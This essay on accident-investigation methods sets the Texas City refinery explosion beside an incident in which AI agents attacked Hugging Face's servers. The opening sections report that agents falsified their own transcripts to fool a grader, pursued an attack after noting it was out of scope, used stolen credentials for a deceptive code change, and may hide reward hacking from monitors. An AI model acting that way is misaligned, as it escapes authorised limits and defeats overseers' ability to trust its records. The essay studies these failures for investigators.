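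Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because their automated search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests. To prepare a falsification, an agent also had to run commands that do appear in its transcript, which an investigator can look for. Some agents wanted to erase earlier entries, but the investigators found no sign that any had managed it by July 13.

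OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors read some other record, but neither report identifies one. Until OpenAI explains the difference, investigators should check transcripts against a second source, as they would check readings from any instrument that could be faulty.

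Such sources often exist. An agent that attacks another company's server leaves traces there too, as these agents did in Hugging Face's records. An agent that can falsify its own transcript would also have to alter those records to make them match. Comparing the two is like checking a tower's level reading against the flow into and out of it. That check would have exposed the faulty level reading at Texas City, provided the flow readings were accurate.

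The 7 percent is not a serious problem for reconstructing the broad sequence of events, because hundreds of agents described the same attack to each other as it happened, and Hugging Face saw it from the target's side. It matters more for establishing what a single agent did at a particular moment. It would also matter more in a future incident if agents used the technique to hide actions from people. In this case, nearly all their written reasoning about tampering concerned the automated grader.

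### Written reasoning as testimony

A plant's control system records what operators did but not what they were thinking. An AI agent's chain of thought appears to record its reasoning as well. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Investigators could not have told from the commands alone whether these agents had misunderstood their instructions or ignored them.

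But a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples whose correct answer was always "A." The models became more likely to choose A, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Those models are now very old and were not trained to reason at length as current agents are, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what influenced the answer.

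Training can make the problem worse. Ezell and colleagues also describe how Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model for writing about reward hacking. Under strong pressure, models could learn to hide their intention while continuing to reward hack. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which makes the reasoning in this case more credible. The agents also worked hard to falsify their recorded actions but showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the grader would not look at it. People tend to be more candid when they think nobody is listening, but it is unproven whether this holds for models.

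Investigators would lose more if models came to write down less of their reasoning. Even if no model meant to deceive, the transcript would then shrink to a list of actions, much like the record from a plant. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and warns that AI systems may become harder to audit and monitor, and harder to investigate after an incident.

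Investigators can treat a chain of thought like a witness statement. It is good evidence that an idea came up, but weaker evidence that the idea caused what followed. The evidence is stronger when the agent's later actions fit the chain of thought, and when many agents with no reason to coordinate give the same account.

### An analyst that took part in the attack

Nobody could read all of this material in six days because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used the model to search every transcript for 12 kinds of behavior, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The search used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Its findings ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could.

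GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. A chemical accident board would not let a member of the night shift analyze the control-room data. Similarly, the model might be lenient toward agents like itself or deliberately mislead the investigators. The investigators found no instance of lying, but they doubt they would have noticed one.

They did find mistakes and misplaced sympathy. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst that summarized this transcript did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because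 other agents on the message board had given the attacking agent approval.

This affects some findings more than others. A person could check a striking passage the model pointed to by reading the transcript, but had no passage to check when the model reported finding nothing. For instance, the model found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, none of which did. That count could be too low if the model missed cases, and the finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people could be wrong for the same reason. One way to test such results would be to have human readers and another company's model review a random set of transcripts, then compare what they find.

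### The disagreement over motive

These weaknesses are all relevant to the main disagreement between the two reports, which is about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they did it to find solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators took 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives in their reasoning, allowing more than one per agent. The model labeled 97 of the transcripts as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

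The categories also overlap. A record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution or show how the scorer had judged the attempt. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent noticed a restricted dataset of such records, made by a different model on a similar test. The agent that first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server also hoped to find hidden logs from earlier attempts at its task. In its reasoning, it noted that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, which doesn't fit neatly under either motive.

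The scorer was probably the main motive for most agents, but a large minority may have been looking for answers, and many wanted both. The order of events is stronger evidence that the scorer was the main motive than the labels are, since the agents could already generate the flags before the attack. OpenAI's figures also support this. About 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved, and an agent that thought its task impossible had little reason to look for a solution.

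### Complete records and locked models

Despite these problems, the record of the Hugging Face intrusion is far richer than anything the CSB had at Texas City, where the night shift's handover was one line in a logbook. Investigators of the intrusion could follow an idea from the agent that first had it to the others that read its message and acted on it. They can also share identical copies of the message board with any number of teams, whereas only one team can dig up a crater. If they compute a hash of each file, a short code derived from its contents, they can confirm later that nobody has altered the copy.

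However, a complete record is useful only to people who are allowed to see it and can find the relevant part. OpenAI had the missing transcripts all along, but collecting most of them still took three visits.

The other great advantage is that investigators can, in principle, run the same model again, whereas the CSB could not restart the tower to see whether it would overflow. The outside investigators could not do so in this case, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. That was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it also kept the most important evidence from the investigators. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure programs in which investigators can use a model on the company's premises with technical support. Even with that access,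 a faithful rerun would have depended on how well OpenAI could recreate the agents' setting, which included hundreds of other agents, a shared software service that OpenAI has since removed from the agents' environment, and Hugging Face's live systems.

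## From a sequence of events to a map of causes

A timeline shows what happened and when, but not which events mattered. In the hours before the Texas City explosion, the control room crew held a safety meeting, a supervisor left, an alarm failed to sound and a valve stayed shut. Only some of these helped cause the accident. Investigators have several methods for identifying those events and tracing them back to the decisions behind them. The CSB used a timeline and a tree of causes at Texas City, and its findings are detailed enough to try the other methods on the same accident.

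### The counterfactual test

The basic test for a suspected causal factor is to imagine the day of the accident without it but with everything else unchanged. The factor passes if the accident would not have happened or would have done less harm.

The office trailers clearly count as a cause of the deaths. The vapor would still have exploded without them, but all 15 people who died were in or near them. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP had put the trailers across the road from the unit where the contractors were working, mainly for convenience.

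Investigators can also use the test to rule out possible causes. The CSB asked whether phone calls or the safety meeting had distracted the control room operator. It ruled this out because the calls were few and short, and it found no sign in the control system's records that the meeting had affected the operator's decisions. A broken low-level alarm on the tower was not a cause either, because the tower had too much liquid in it.

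A valve for manually venting gas from the tower failed a check before the restart. Under BP's rules, the restart should not have gone ahead without it. The CSB found that the valve did not directly contribute to the overfilling, so breaking this rule was not a cause of it. But the board still listed the valve among the instruments whose failure contributed to the accident, which shows how easily breaking a rule can be confused with causing an accident.

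For some factors, the answer depends on what the investigator imagines in their place. The blowdown drum at Texas City was too small as well as not being connected to a flare. Connecting that drum to a flare might only have changed the kind of accident, but a flare with a large enough drum would probably have prevented it. Accidents at two refineries that did have flares show what could have gone wrong. In 1994, at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales, liquid flowed into a tower for several hours with the outlet shut. A pipe leading from the flare drum broke and released flammable material, which exploded. In December 2005, a tower overfilled at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Liquid filled the flare drum and got into the fuel gas supply, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

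The CSB was probably right to count the tower's failed second high-level alarm as a cause, because the day operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. But nobody can be sure that a working alarm would have changed the outcome. It would have sounded during the night, when an operator deliberately filled the tower past the level that should have triggered it. By morning the crew might have been ignoring it, as they ignored the first alarm.

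The role of fatigue is even harder to establish, because nobody could repeat the morning with a rested operator. The CSB borrowed a method from NASA and the National Transportation Safety Board for judging whether the conditions for fatigue were present and whether fatigue contributed to the mistakes. The day operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was losing about an hour and a half of sleep a night, or 43.5 hours in total. Tired people often fixate on a symptom, and before the explosion the crew kept relieving the pressure in the tower without effectively asking why it was rising.

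The CSB concluded that fatigue likely contributed. There is strong evidence that the operator was tired, but weaker evidence that a rested operator would have acted differently. A rested operator would have seen the same false level reading, and crews had also filled the tower too high in most earlier startups.

### Why-trees and the "five whys"

The counterfactual test deals with one factor at a time, while a why-tree shows how the factors fit together. The investigator writes the harm at the top and, under each event, whatever was needed to produce it. An AND branch means that all the conditions below it had to be present, and an OR branch means that any one of them would have been enough.

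The CSB's own tree, which it calls a logic tree, takes up 14 pages. A much smaller one based on its findings might look like this:

- An explosion killed 15 people. (AND)
  - A flammable cloud formed near the ground. (AND)
    - The tower overflowed. (AND)
      - Liquid flowed in for about three hours with little or none flowing out.
      - No person or device stopped the inflow in time.
    - The overflow reached the open air. (AND)
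      - The blowdown drum was too small to hold it.
      - The drum's stack opened into the air.
  - Something ignited the cloud. (OR)
    - A diesel truck was idling nearby.
    - Another vehicle or hot equipment was within reach.
  - People were close to the explosion. (AND)
    - BP had placed trailers beside the unit.
    - Nobody cleared the area for the restart.

Removing any one cause in an AND branch prevents the event above it, but in an OR branch every alternative has to be removed. The truck is therefore a poor target for prevention, because another vehicle might have ignited the cloud in its place. A map issued to contractors already banned parking along that road, yet investigators found many vehicles there after the explosion. Ignition wasn't inevitable, though, since the same blowdown system released at least six vapor clouds at or near ground level between 1994 and 2004 that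 did not explode.

Investigators can also use OR branches for explanations they can't choose between. The CSB thought the broken vent valve had either a sticking stem or an intermittent fault in the air supply that moved it. A tree can include both possibilities until a test eliminates one.

Investigators usually extend a branch until they reach a root cause. If the evidence runs out first, they end the branch there and mark the cause as unknown.

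The level transmitter, for example, had a cylinder hanging in the liquid, which pushed up harder on the cylinder as the level rose. Once the cylinder was submerged, adding more liquid above it didn't change the reading. But liquid becomes less dense as it warms and gives less lift, so as the tower heated up, the reading fell while the real level rose. The reading would have been less misleading if the instrument had been set for the liquid's density at operating temperature. It wasn't, probably because its data sheet was out of date. Technicians also had no written procedure for calibrating it.

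The branch can end with a maintenance program that did not keep such information current. Correcting the program would help with other instruments too. An investigator could also go on to ask who set the maintenance budget, and choosing where to stop leaves room for bias.

The "five whys" is a popular shortcut. The investigator asks why something happened, then asks why about the answer, and continues for about five rounds. At Texas City it could go like this:

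1. Why did the tower overflow? The outlet valve stayed shut.
2. Why? The operator believed that the heavy liquid should not go to storage.
3. Why? The instructions, given by phone and radio, were rushed and vague.
4. Why? Nobody had written them in the logbook or the startup procedure.
5. Why? BP had no policy for effective communication between shifts.

All five answers agree with the CSB's findings, and a rule on shift handovers would be worth having. But the chain never reaches the false level reading, the small drum or the trailers. Another investigator might answer the first question by saying that the instruments gave the operator false readings, and end up tracing the accident to maintenance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls this trap "root cause seduction". It says that believing in a single root cause gives people an illusion of control, and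 they go on fixing symptoms while the process that produced them continues.

A why-tree can show more than a single chain of causes, but it is hard to use for conditions that vary by degree. Fatigue and poor training make many errors more likely without being strictly necessary for any of them, so they don't fit neatly under AND or OR.

### Barrier analysis

In barrier analysis, investigators start with the protections and compare what each was meant to do with what it did. Most of the entries below come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's instrument tests and its review of BP's procedures.

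| Barrier | Intended function | What it did | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | Show the depth of liquid at the bottom of the tower | Showed a falling level while the tower filled | Settings did not match the liquid's density |
| Second high-level alarm | Warn independently that the level was too high | Stayed silent | Worn, misaligned parts jammed |
| Sight glass | Let workers check the level by eye | Showed nothing useful | Nobody had cleaned it |
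| Startup procedure | Keep the level near 50 percent and send liquid to storage | Had little influence on the crew | It ignored recurring problems and did not explain the danger of overfilling |
| Experienced supervision | Catch mistakes during the restart | Ended when the supervisor left | Managers assigned no qualified replacement |
| Relief valves | Protect the tower from high pressure | Opened as designed | They did not fail |
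| Blowdown drum and stack | Dispose of the released material safely | Overflowed into the air | Too small for the liquid, with no flare |
| Drum's high-level alarm | Warn that the drum was filling | Gave no warning before the explosion | Damaged float |
| Pre-startup safety review | Clear nonessential people from the area | Had no effect | Nobody carried it out |
| Trailer siting review | Keep people a safe distance from the unit | Let the trailers stay | The reviewers had no training in the required analysis |

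The table shows that the tower had three ways to measure a high level, and all three were useless. They were also less independent than they appeared. Technicians needed a readable sight glass to calibrate the transmitter properly, so dirt on the glass weakened both barriers, and the same maintenance program was responsible for all three.

BP's safety studies made this worse. In one, reviewers decided that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, partly because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. But the refinery never put these instruments on its list of critical equipment, which would have called for more careful maintenance.

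The drum's alarm had a similar problem. Technicians often tested it by pushing the float up with a rod, which made the alarm sound even though the float was damaged and could not rise properly by itself. The test therefore did not show whether rising liquid would set off the alarm.

Barriers also differ in reliability. The Center for Chemical Process Safety ranks passive measures, such as storing less of a dangerous material, above active ones, such as automatic shutdowns. Procedures come last because they depend on people making the right decision even when they are tired or busy. The Texas City tower had no automatic device to cut off the inflow when the level got too high, so even with perfect instruments, an operator would have had to notice the problem and act in time to prevent overfilling.

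The table doesn't include an automatic cutoff because the plant didn't have one. Barrier analysis can miss a barrier that nobody installed, unless investigators compare the plant with good practice elsewhere. After the 1994 accident at Milford Haven, for instance, the British safety regulator had recommended automatic protection against overfilling. The table also lists the barriers separately and does not show why so many were in poor condition at once.

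### AcciMap: from the equipment to the regulator

An AcciMap is a diagram that arranges an accident's causes by level, with equipment at the bottom and government at the top, and arrows from each cause to its effects. It grew out of the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that safety depends on decisions at many levels, from lawmakers and company managers to the people who run the equipment. Researchers usually study each level separately, so they can miss how a decision at one level affects the others.

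Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, number of passengers, harbor and sailing schedule. Each decision could look like a sensible way to save time or money, but hardly anyone was in a position to see how they combined.

Rasmussen and a colleague later developed these ideas into the AcciMap method. HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap*, a guide from an oil-industry group, tells analysts to begin with the immediate causes in the bottom rows and then take them one at a time. Applied to the CSB's findings, the method gives a map like this one:

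| Level | Causes at Texas City |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | OSHA withdrew a 1992 citation over a similar blowdown system. It focused inspections on plants with high injury rates. |
| Industry standards | The guide to locating buildings set no minimum distance for trailers. No guideline limited refinery workers' hours. |
| BP's board and executives | They ordered deep cost cuts and judged safety mainly by injury rates. No board member was responsible for checking major-accident prevention. |
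| Site management | Managers cut training, tolerated poor maintenance, kept the old blowdown system and did not investigate risky startups. |
| Operators and supervisors | The crew was tired and short-staffed, had unclear instructions and often filled the tower above the specified level. |
| Equipment and surroundings | The level instruments failed, the drum was too small and the trailers were too close. |

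The arrows are the useful part of the map, and one path leads from the regulator down to the open stack. In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery because relief valves on another unit did not discharge to a safe place, and suggested a flare as one solution. Amoco, then the refinery's owner, argued that its design met industry standards. OSHA withdrew the citation in a 1994 settlement and never inspected the refinery to check whether Amoco had dealt with the hazard.

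Amoco's rules called for converting blowdown systems like this one during major modifications. In 1997 the company replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment without adding a flare. In 2002, after BP had taken over, engineers building a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make it large enough for this unit too. Leaving this unit out would save $150,000. The refinery manager decided to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases."

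The trailers have their own path on the map of causes. The American Petroleum Institute's guide let each company choose its own criteria for acceptable risk. BP's refinery used a workbook, inherited from Amoco, that required an analysis for any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit. The team reviewing the first trailer correctly noted that the analysis was required, but nobody on the team knew how to do one, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Contractors moved in before the review was complete, and BP added nine more trailers without any review.

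Cost cuts affected staffing and training at the unit. In 1999 BP's leadership told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. Texas City came close to that target, partly by reducing staff, and merged two control room jobs into one. The remaining operator was responsible for three units. BP estimated that running them in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, which left little time for a startup. Between 1998 and 2004 the training department serving Texas City and nearby BP sites shrank from 28 people to eight, and much of its teaching moved to computers. The operators had no simulator on which to practice handling an overfilled tower.

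The link between budgets and the broken instruments is less direct. An internal BP review in 2002 found that maintenance spending had fallen 41 percent during the 1990s and said the refinery's poor reliability was "clearly linked" to reduced spending. That is good evidence about the refinery in general, but the CSB found more specific reasons for the faulty level transmitter, including an outdated data sheet and a decision to delay repairs until after the restart. More money might have led to better records and a less rushed restart, but it would not have guaranteed either.

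BP's reliance on injury rates helps explain why its leaders misjudged the danger. These rates mostly reflect common accidents, such as falls. A refinery can reduce falls while its alarms and pipes deteriorate, and explosions are too rare to affect the rate until one happens. In July 2004 the Texas City site reported its best injury rate ever, though three workers died there that year. OSHA also used injury rates to decide where to inspect, so the same measure could mislead both the company and its regulator. OSHA had carried out only one process safety inspection at the refinery, according to CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight*.

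Rasmussen also had an explanation for how working practices become dangerous without anyone deciding to take a large risk. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which gradually moves a workplace toward the limit of what is safe. People usually can't see the limit, and each time nothing goes wrong, the new practice looks more normal.

The Texas City startups fit this pattern. Crews filled the tower above the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005. The high-level alarm went off 65 times in those startups and the low-level alarm nine times. Operators kept the level high to protect the furnace. They had much less reason to worry about overfilling, because their training did not cover its dangers and no earlier startup in that period had ended in an explosion.

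This also explains why investigators can nearly always find a broken rule. Rasmussen notes that people rarely follow work instructions to the letter, since whoever writes them can't foresee every situation. After an accident, someone near the end of the sequence will usually have broken a rule by doing what everyone normally did.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Texas City report includes an organizational timeline from the 1950s to the day of the explosion, but no AcciMap. It divides its conclusions into root causes and contributing causes. The board has since produced at least one AcciMap, listed as "Acci Map" among its online investigation documents, alongside laboratory and metallurgical reports.

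The CSB's ranking mostly reflects how broadly a cause affected the company, not how certain its effect on this accident was. The CSB listed weak oversight by directors, budget cuts and poor design as root causes, but the lack of a protective policy on trailers only as a contributing cause. Yet moving the trailers would almost certainly have saved more lives that day than adding a safety expert to BP's board.

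An AcciMap has the same limitation. An arrow shows that one thing contributed to another but not how much, and an arrow based on a laboratory test looks the same as one based on an opinion about company culture. Because the template has a row for every level, analysts may also be tempted to fill every row.

### CAST: why each decision made sense

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) from the idea that an accident doesn't always require something to break. She writes in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions among working parts.

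Texas City had at least one such interaction. When the operator finally opened the outlet valve, the heat exchanger warmed the incoming liquid, which helped the nearly full tower boil over. Opening the valve was a reasonable response to a lack of outflow, and the exchanger worked as designed, so neither would appear on a list of faults.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a control problem. An analysis begins with the hazard and the safety constraint, a condition the system must maintain to prevent that hazard. The investigator then draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, what commands each controller can give and what information it gets back. A controller can be a person, a device, a company department or a regulator.

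Each controller acts on what Leveson calls a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. For a human operator, this is roughly what the operator believes about the plant. If the picture is wrong, a sensible decision can be dangerous. Investigators using CAST therefore ask why each controller's actions made sense at the time. This partly guards against hindsight, since anyone reading about the explosion already knows the tower was full.

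For the day operator at Texas City, the control loop looked like this:

| Part of the loop | At Texas City |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Flammable liquid escapes from the tower |
| Safety constraint | The liquid must stay below a safe height |
| Controller | The control room operator |
| Available actions | Reduce the inflow, open the outlet valve or lower the heat |
| Information received | Level, flow and pressure readings, and alarms |
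| Operator's picture | The level was slightly high and falling as the tower warmed |

The operator's understanding of the situation was wrong, but most of the information supported it. The falling reading, the silent second alarm and even the high pressure fitted a normal startup, and the mix-up over storage made the closed valve seem correct.

Comparing the liquid entering the tower with the liquid leaving it could have exposed the mistake. At 20,000 barrels a day, about 830 barrels entered each hour. After three hours with no outflow, the tower would have gained about 2,500 barrels, or more than 100,000 gallons. But the control system showed the inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. The startup procedure didn't include this calculation, and training had not stressed its importance. One of the flow readings was also wrong.

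BP had not written down the safety constraint. Its list of safe operating limits for the unit gave a maximum pressure for this tower but no maximum level. The operator was supposed to keep the level near 50 percent, but crews treated that as a target they could adjust.

The next step is to ask the same questions of the managers who were supposed to control how crews ran startups. BP had a program that recorded when equipment went outside its limits, but nobody had turned on the feature that reported these events to managers, and the program had no upper limit for the tower's level anyway. The control system held five years of data showing that crews regularly overfilled the tower, but engineers and supervisors said they did not know this, so the startups looked normal to them.

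This way of thinking explains the operator's actions well, but it explains senior managers' actions less well because some of them had accurate warnings. According to the site's 2005 business plan, the refinery would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Late in 2004, BP's refining leadership had asked the site for another 25 percent budget cut. The site's leader objected because of the refinery's condition and got less than half of the money back. In such cases, investigators have to look at what managers were rewarded for and what they had the power to change, because missing information is not the main problem.

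CAST also takes a lot of work. An investigator needs access to people at every level and has to reconstruct what they knew before the accident, often after those people have learned how it ended. The analysis can produce a long list of problems with no clear order of importance. Still, it can show how several reasonable decisions and parts that work properly can together cause an accident, which the other methods tend to miss.

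### Two investigations of the same explosion

A good method should lead different investigators to similar conclusions. Texas City offers a limited check on this because BP and the CSB both investigated it.

BP's team published its final report in December 2005, 15 months before the CSB published its own. The team had used a form of the counterfactual test in its earlier interim report. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, the team identified four critical factors without which the accident would not have occurred, including the loss of containment. The final report added management failures, which EHS Today's *BP* describes as including poor communication between levels of the company and the lack of an adequate early warning system.

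The two teams therefore agreed on a good deal, but they disagreed about the role of spending decisions. A BP spokesperson told a trade publication that the company's report did not identify funding and budget decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest were key factors in the refinery's decline.

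BP and the CSB also placed different emphasis on the operators. BP stressed that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. That is probably true, so the crew's departures from the procedures pass the counterfactual test as a cause. The CSB accepted that the crew had departed from the procedures but asked why this was so common, and why managers certified the startup procedure as current every year when crews regularly worked another way. Better procedures, better supervision or an automatic cutoff might each have prevented the accident too. The counterfactual test can identify the lack of each as a cause, but it can't determine which cause deserves the most attention.

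At the CSB's urging, BP set up a third inquiry, an independent panel under former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel's job did not include finding the root causes of the explosion, but it found significant process safety problems at all five sites. This supports the CSB's view that the weaknesses extended beyond one crew or one refinery. However, the other four refineries had not had a similar disaster, which suggests that company-wide weaknesses were not enough to cause one and that the closed valve and faulty instruments also mattered.

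These investigations don't show how reliable the methods are. The CSB coordinated with BP's team and drew on its report, so their conclusions were not independent. The teams also had different aims, and BP had an interest in the answer. A fairer test would be to give several teams the same evidence, keep them apart and count the causes and links they had in common. At Texas City, at least, the teams disagreed mostly about the upper levels of the map, where there was less physical evidence and more room for judgment.

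Investigators can make such disagreements easier to settle by showing how they reached each conclusion. In *Integration of a causal analysis process into an accident investigation organisation*, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch asks for a logical, structured analysis that is supported by evidence and traceable. If every arrow on a map has a source, a reader who doubts the link between budgets and maintenance can check it without redoing the whole investigation.

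### What each part is supposed to do

All of these methods depend on knowing what each part of a system is supposed to do. A barrier table must list each barrier's intended function. The counterfactual test often compares a broken part with a working one. An analyst using CAST needs to know what each controller was responsible for. At a refinery, a part's intended function is usually easy to establish. For example, a level transmitter should report the depth of liquid within a certain range, and a laboratory can test whether it does.

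Many parts of an AI system are similar. The shared software service in the Hugging Face case would fit easily into a barrier table, because its intended function was clear and engineers could find the flaws that agents used.

The model fits less well. OpenAI did not specify the correct action for every situation. The agents' persistence and teamwork contributed to the intrusion, but these traits were also close to what OpenAI had trained for.

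An investigator could reasonably say that the agents malfunctioned because they broke a written instruction to use only the specified flaw. But that instruction doesn't fully describe how a properly working model would behave. Such a model might have given up, reported that the task was impossible or asked for help. The CSB could compare a jammed alarm with how it was meant to work, but OpenAI had no properly working copy of this model. Before investigators can ask what would have happened if the model had worked properly, they have to decide what "properly" means and then find a way to test it.

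CAST avoids part of this difficulty because an investigator can set a constraint for the whole system, such as keeping agents out of other companies' computers, without specifying every action the model should take. But investigators using CAST also have to work out what each controller believed and why its decisions made sense. They can ask a control room operator about this, but for an AI agent they have to infer the answers from its transcript.

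## Technical or organizational: where the search for causes stops

A search for causes has no natural end. At Texas City, an investigator could trace the causes from the misleading level transmitter to the maintenance budget, and from there to BP's shareholders. Accident boards usually look past the broken part and the operator's mistake, and stop somewhere in the company's management. They have good reasons for this, though critics argue that the stopping point often depends more on the investigator than on the accident.

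### Why boards look past the operator

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued for going further in *Lessons from Longford* (2000). In 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, killed two workers and cut off most of the state's gas supply for more than two weeks. A heat exchanger had become extremely cold after a pump stopped, and it cracked when workers let hot oil back in. Esso blamed its operators, but a royal commission found that the company had not trained them to recognize the danger. Esso had also moved its engineers from the plant to Melbourne, so the operators had less expert help nearby.

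Hopkins argues that an investigation should explain an operator's error rather than end with it. If Esso had replaced the operators, the next crew would have known just as little about the dangers of cold metal. Causes further from the accident also tend to hold lessons for more companies. A company with no heat exchangers can still learn from what happened when Esso moved its engineers away from the plant.

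Rasmussen, whose work led to the AcciMap, argued that a different event could often have triggered the same accident. In a company under constant pressure to cut costs, many people's normal work makes an accident possible, and then an ordinary variation in somebody's behavior sets it off. He wrote in 1997 that if an extra safety measure had prevented that trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident at another time. At Texas City, a different misunderstanding on a different morning could also have left the outlet valve shut.

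Rasmussen also observed, in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), that investigators tend to stop searching when they reach an event that looks familiar as an explanation and has a known cure. The right place to stop depends on the purpose. Someone assigning blame looks for a person who was in control of their actions, while someone trying to improve the system looks for something to change. They can stop at different points in the same chain of events without either being wrong about the facts.

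### Objections to organizational causes

One objection to tracing accidents back to organizational decisions is that hindsight can bias the investigator. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome judged it to have been more likely, and were largely unaware that knowing it had affected their judgment. A large company makes thousands of decisions about budgets and staff, and an investigator who knows which unit exploded can easily pick out the few that seem to have led to the explosion.

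The best protection is evidence from before the accident. The Texas City business plan that predicted a death within 12 to 18 months is strong evidence because the people who wrote it did not know the accident would happen. An investigator can also check whether managers made similar decisions at plants where nothing went wrong.

Another objection is that investigators pick causes because they can fix them. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators and found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes," those with a remedy already available. The usual definition of a root cause as a correctable reason builds in this preference. That is reasonable for a board whose job is prevention, as long as it doesn't present the fixable causes as the whole explanation. The board can also record causes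 that nobody yet knows how to fix, which may be the ones that most need research.

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), by the same three researchers, examined eight investigation manuals. All eight treated an accident as the result of chains of causes that combine, and they generally covered people, technology, organization and information. Investigators tend to find the kinds of causes their manual tells them to look for, and those causes then become the list of things to repair. This is a good reason to distrust an organizational finding from a method that requires one, and equally to distrust the findings of a method that leaves out management, since its users will mostly find bad parts and bad operators.

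Organizational causes can also be too general to test. Investigators could find a "weak safety culture" at almost any company that has had an accident, and at many that haven't. James Reason, a British psychologist who did much to popularize the search for such causes, later worried that investigators had gone too far. He pointed out that remote conditions are also present on ordinary days, so they do not distinguish a plant that explodes from one that doesn't.

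Reason's point is hard to answer with a single accident, but investigators can partly address it by naming a particular decision instead of using a general label. "BP had a poor safety culture" is nearly impossible to test, because that would require comparing many plants, including those without accidents. If the claim is instead that "a manager declined to make the new flare line large enough for this unit", an engineer can estimate what a larger flare would have done.

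The sociologist Charles Perrow took a more pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in some systems, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and events follow each other too quickly for people to step in. He thought a few serious accidents are inevitable in such systems, however good the management, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. If he is right, an investigator who looks for a bad decision behind every accident will sometimes blame managers for a property of the technology.

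Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Hopkins replied in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that poor management explained the accident better than Perrow's theory did. A similar sequence of events had begun at another reactor 18 months earlier, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Perrow himself thought that most accidents, even in complex systems, had simpler causes. His theory is most useful as a reminder that investigators may find that nobody could reasonably have prevented an accident. They should accept that finding only after looking for earlier warnings.

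### What collections of cases can show

One accident can't show how often organizational causes matter, so researchers also code the causes of many accidents and count them. *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 US accidents from March 2020 to January 2025 that the CSB had briefly summarized but not fully investigated. The accidents killed 14 people, seriously injured 65 and caused $3.5 billion in property damage.

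For each accident, the researchers drew a chain of events, decisions and existing conditions. They then picked factors from a list of 18, labeling the one that led directly to the accident as primary and any others as secondary. The primary factor was asset integrity, which means keeping equipment fit for use, in 22 cases (27 percent), human and organizational factors in 19 (23 percent), and operating procedures in 11 (14 percent). Neither safety culture nor the quality of the plant's hazard analysis was ever the primary factor. The researchers found no case in which the location of buildings or the work of regulators contributed.

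Culture and regulation may matter more often than this suggests, because the coding rule favors whatever is closest to the accident, and a company's culture is almost never that close. The categories also mix technical and organizational causes. A corroded pipe counts as asset integrity whether the corrosion was unforeseeable or a manager had canceled the inspections, and "human and organizational factors" covers both a badly placed valve and a shortage of staff.

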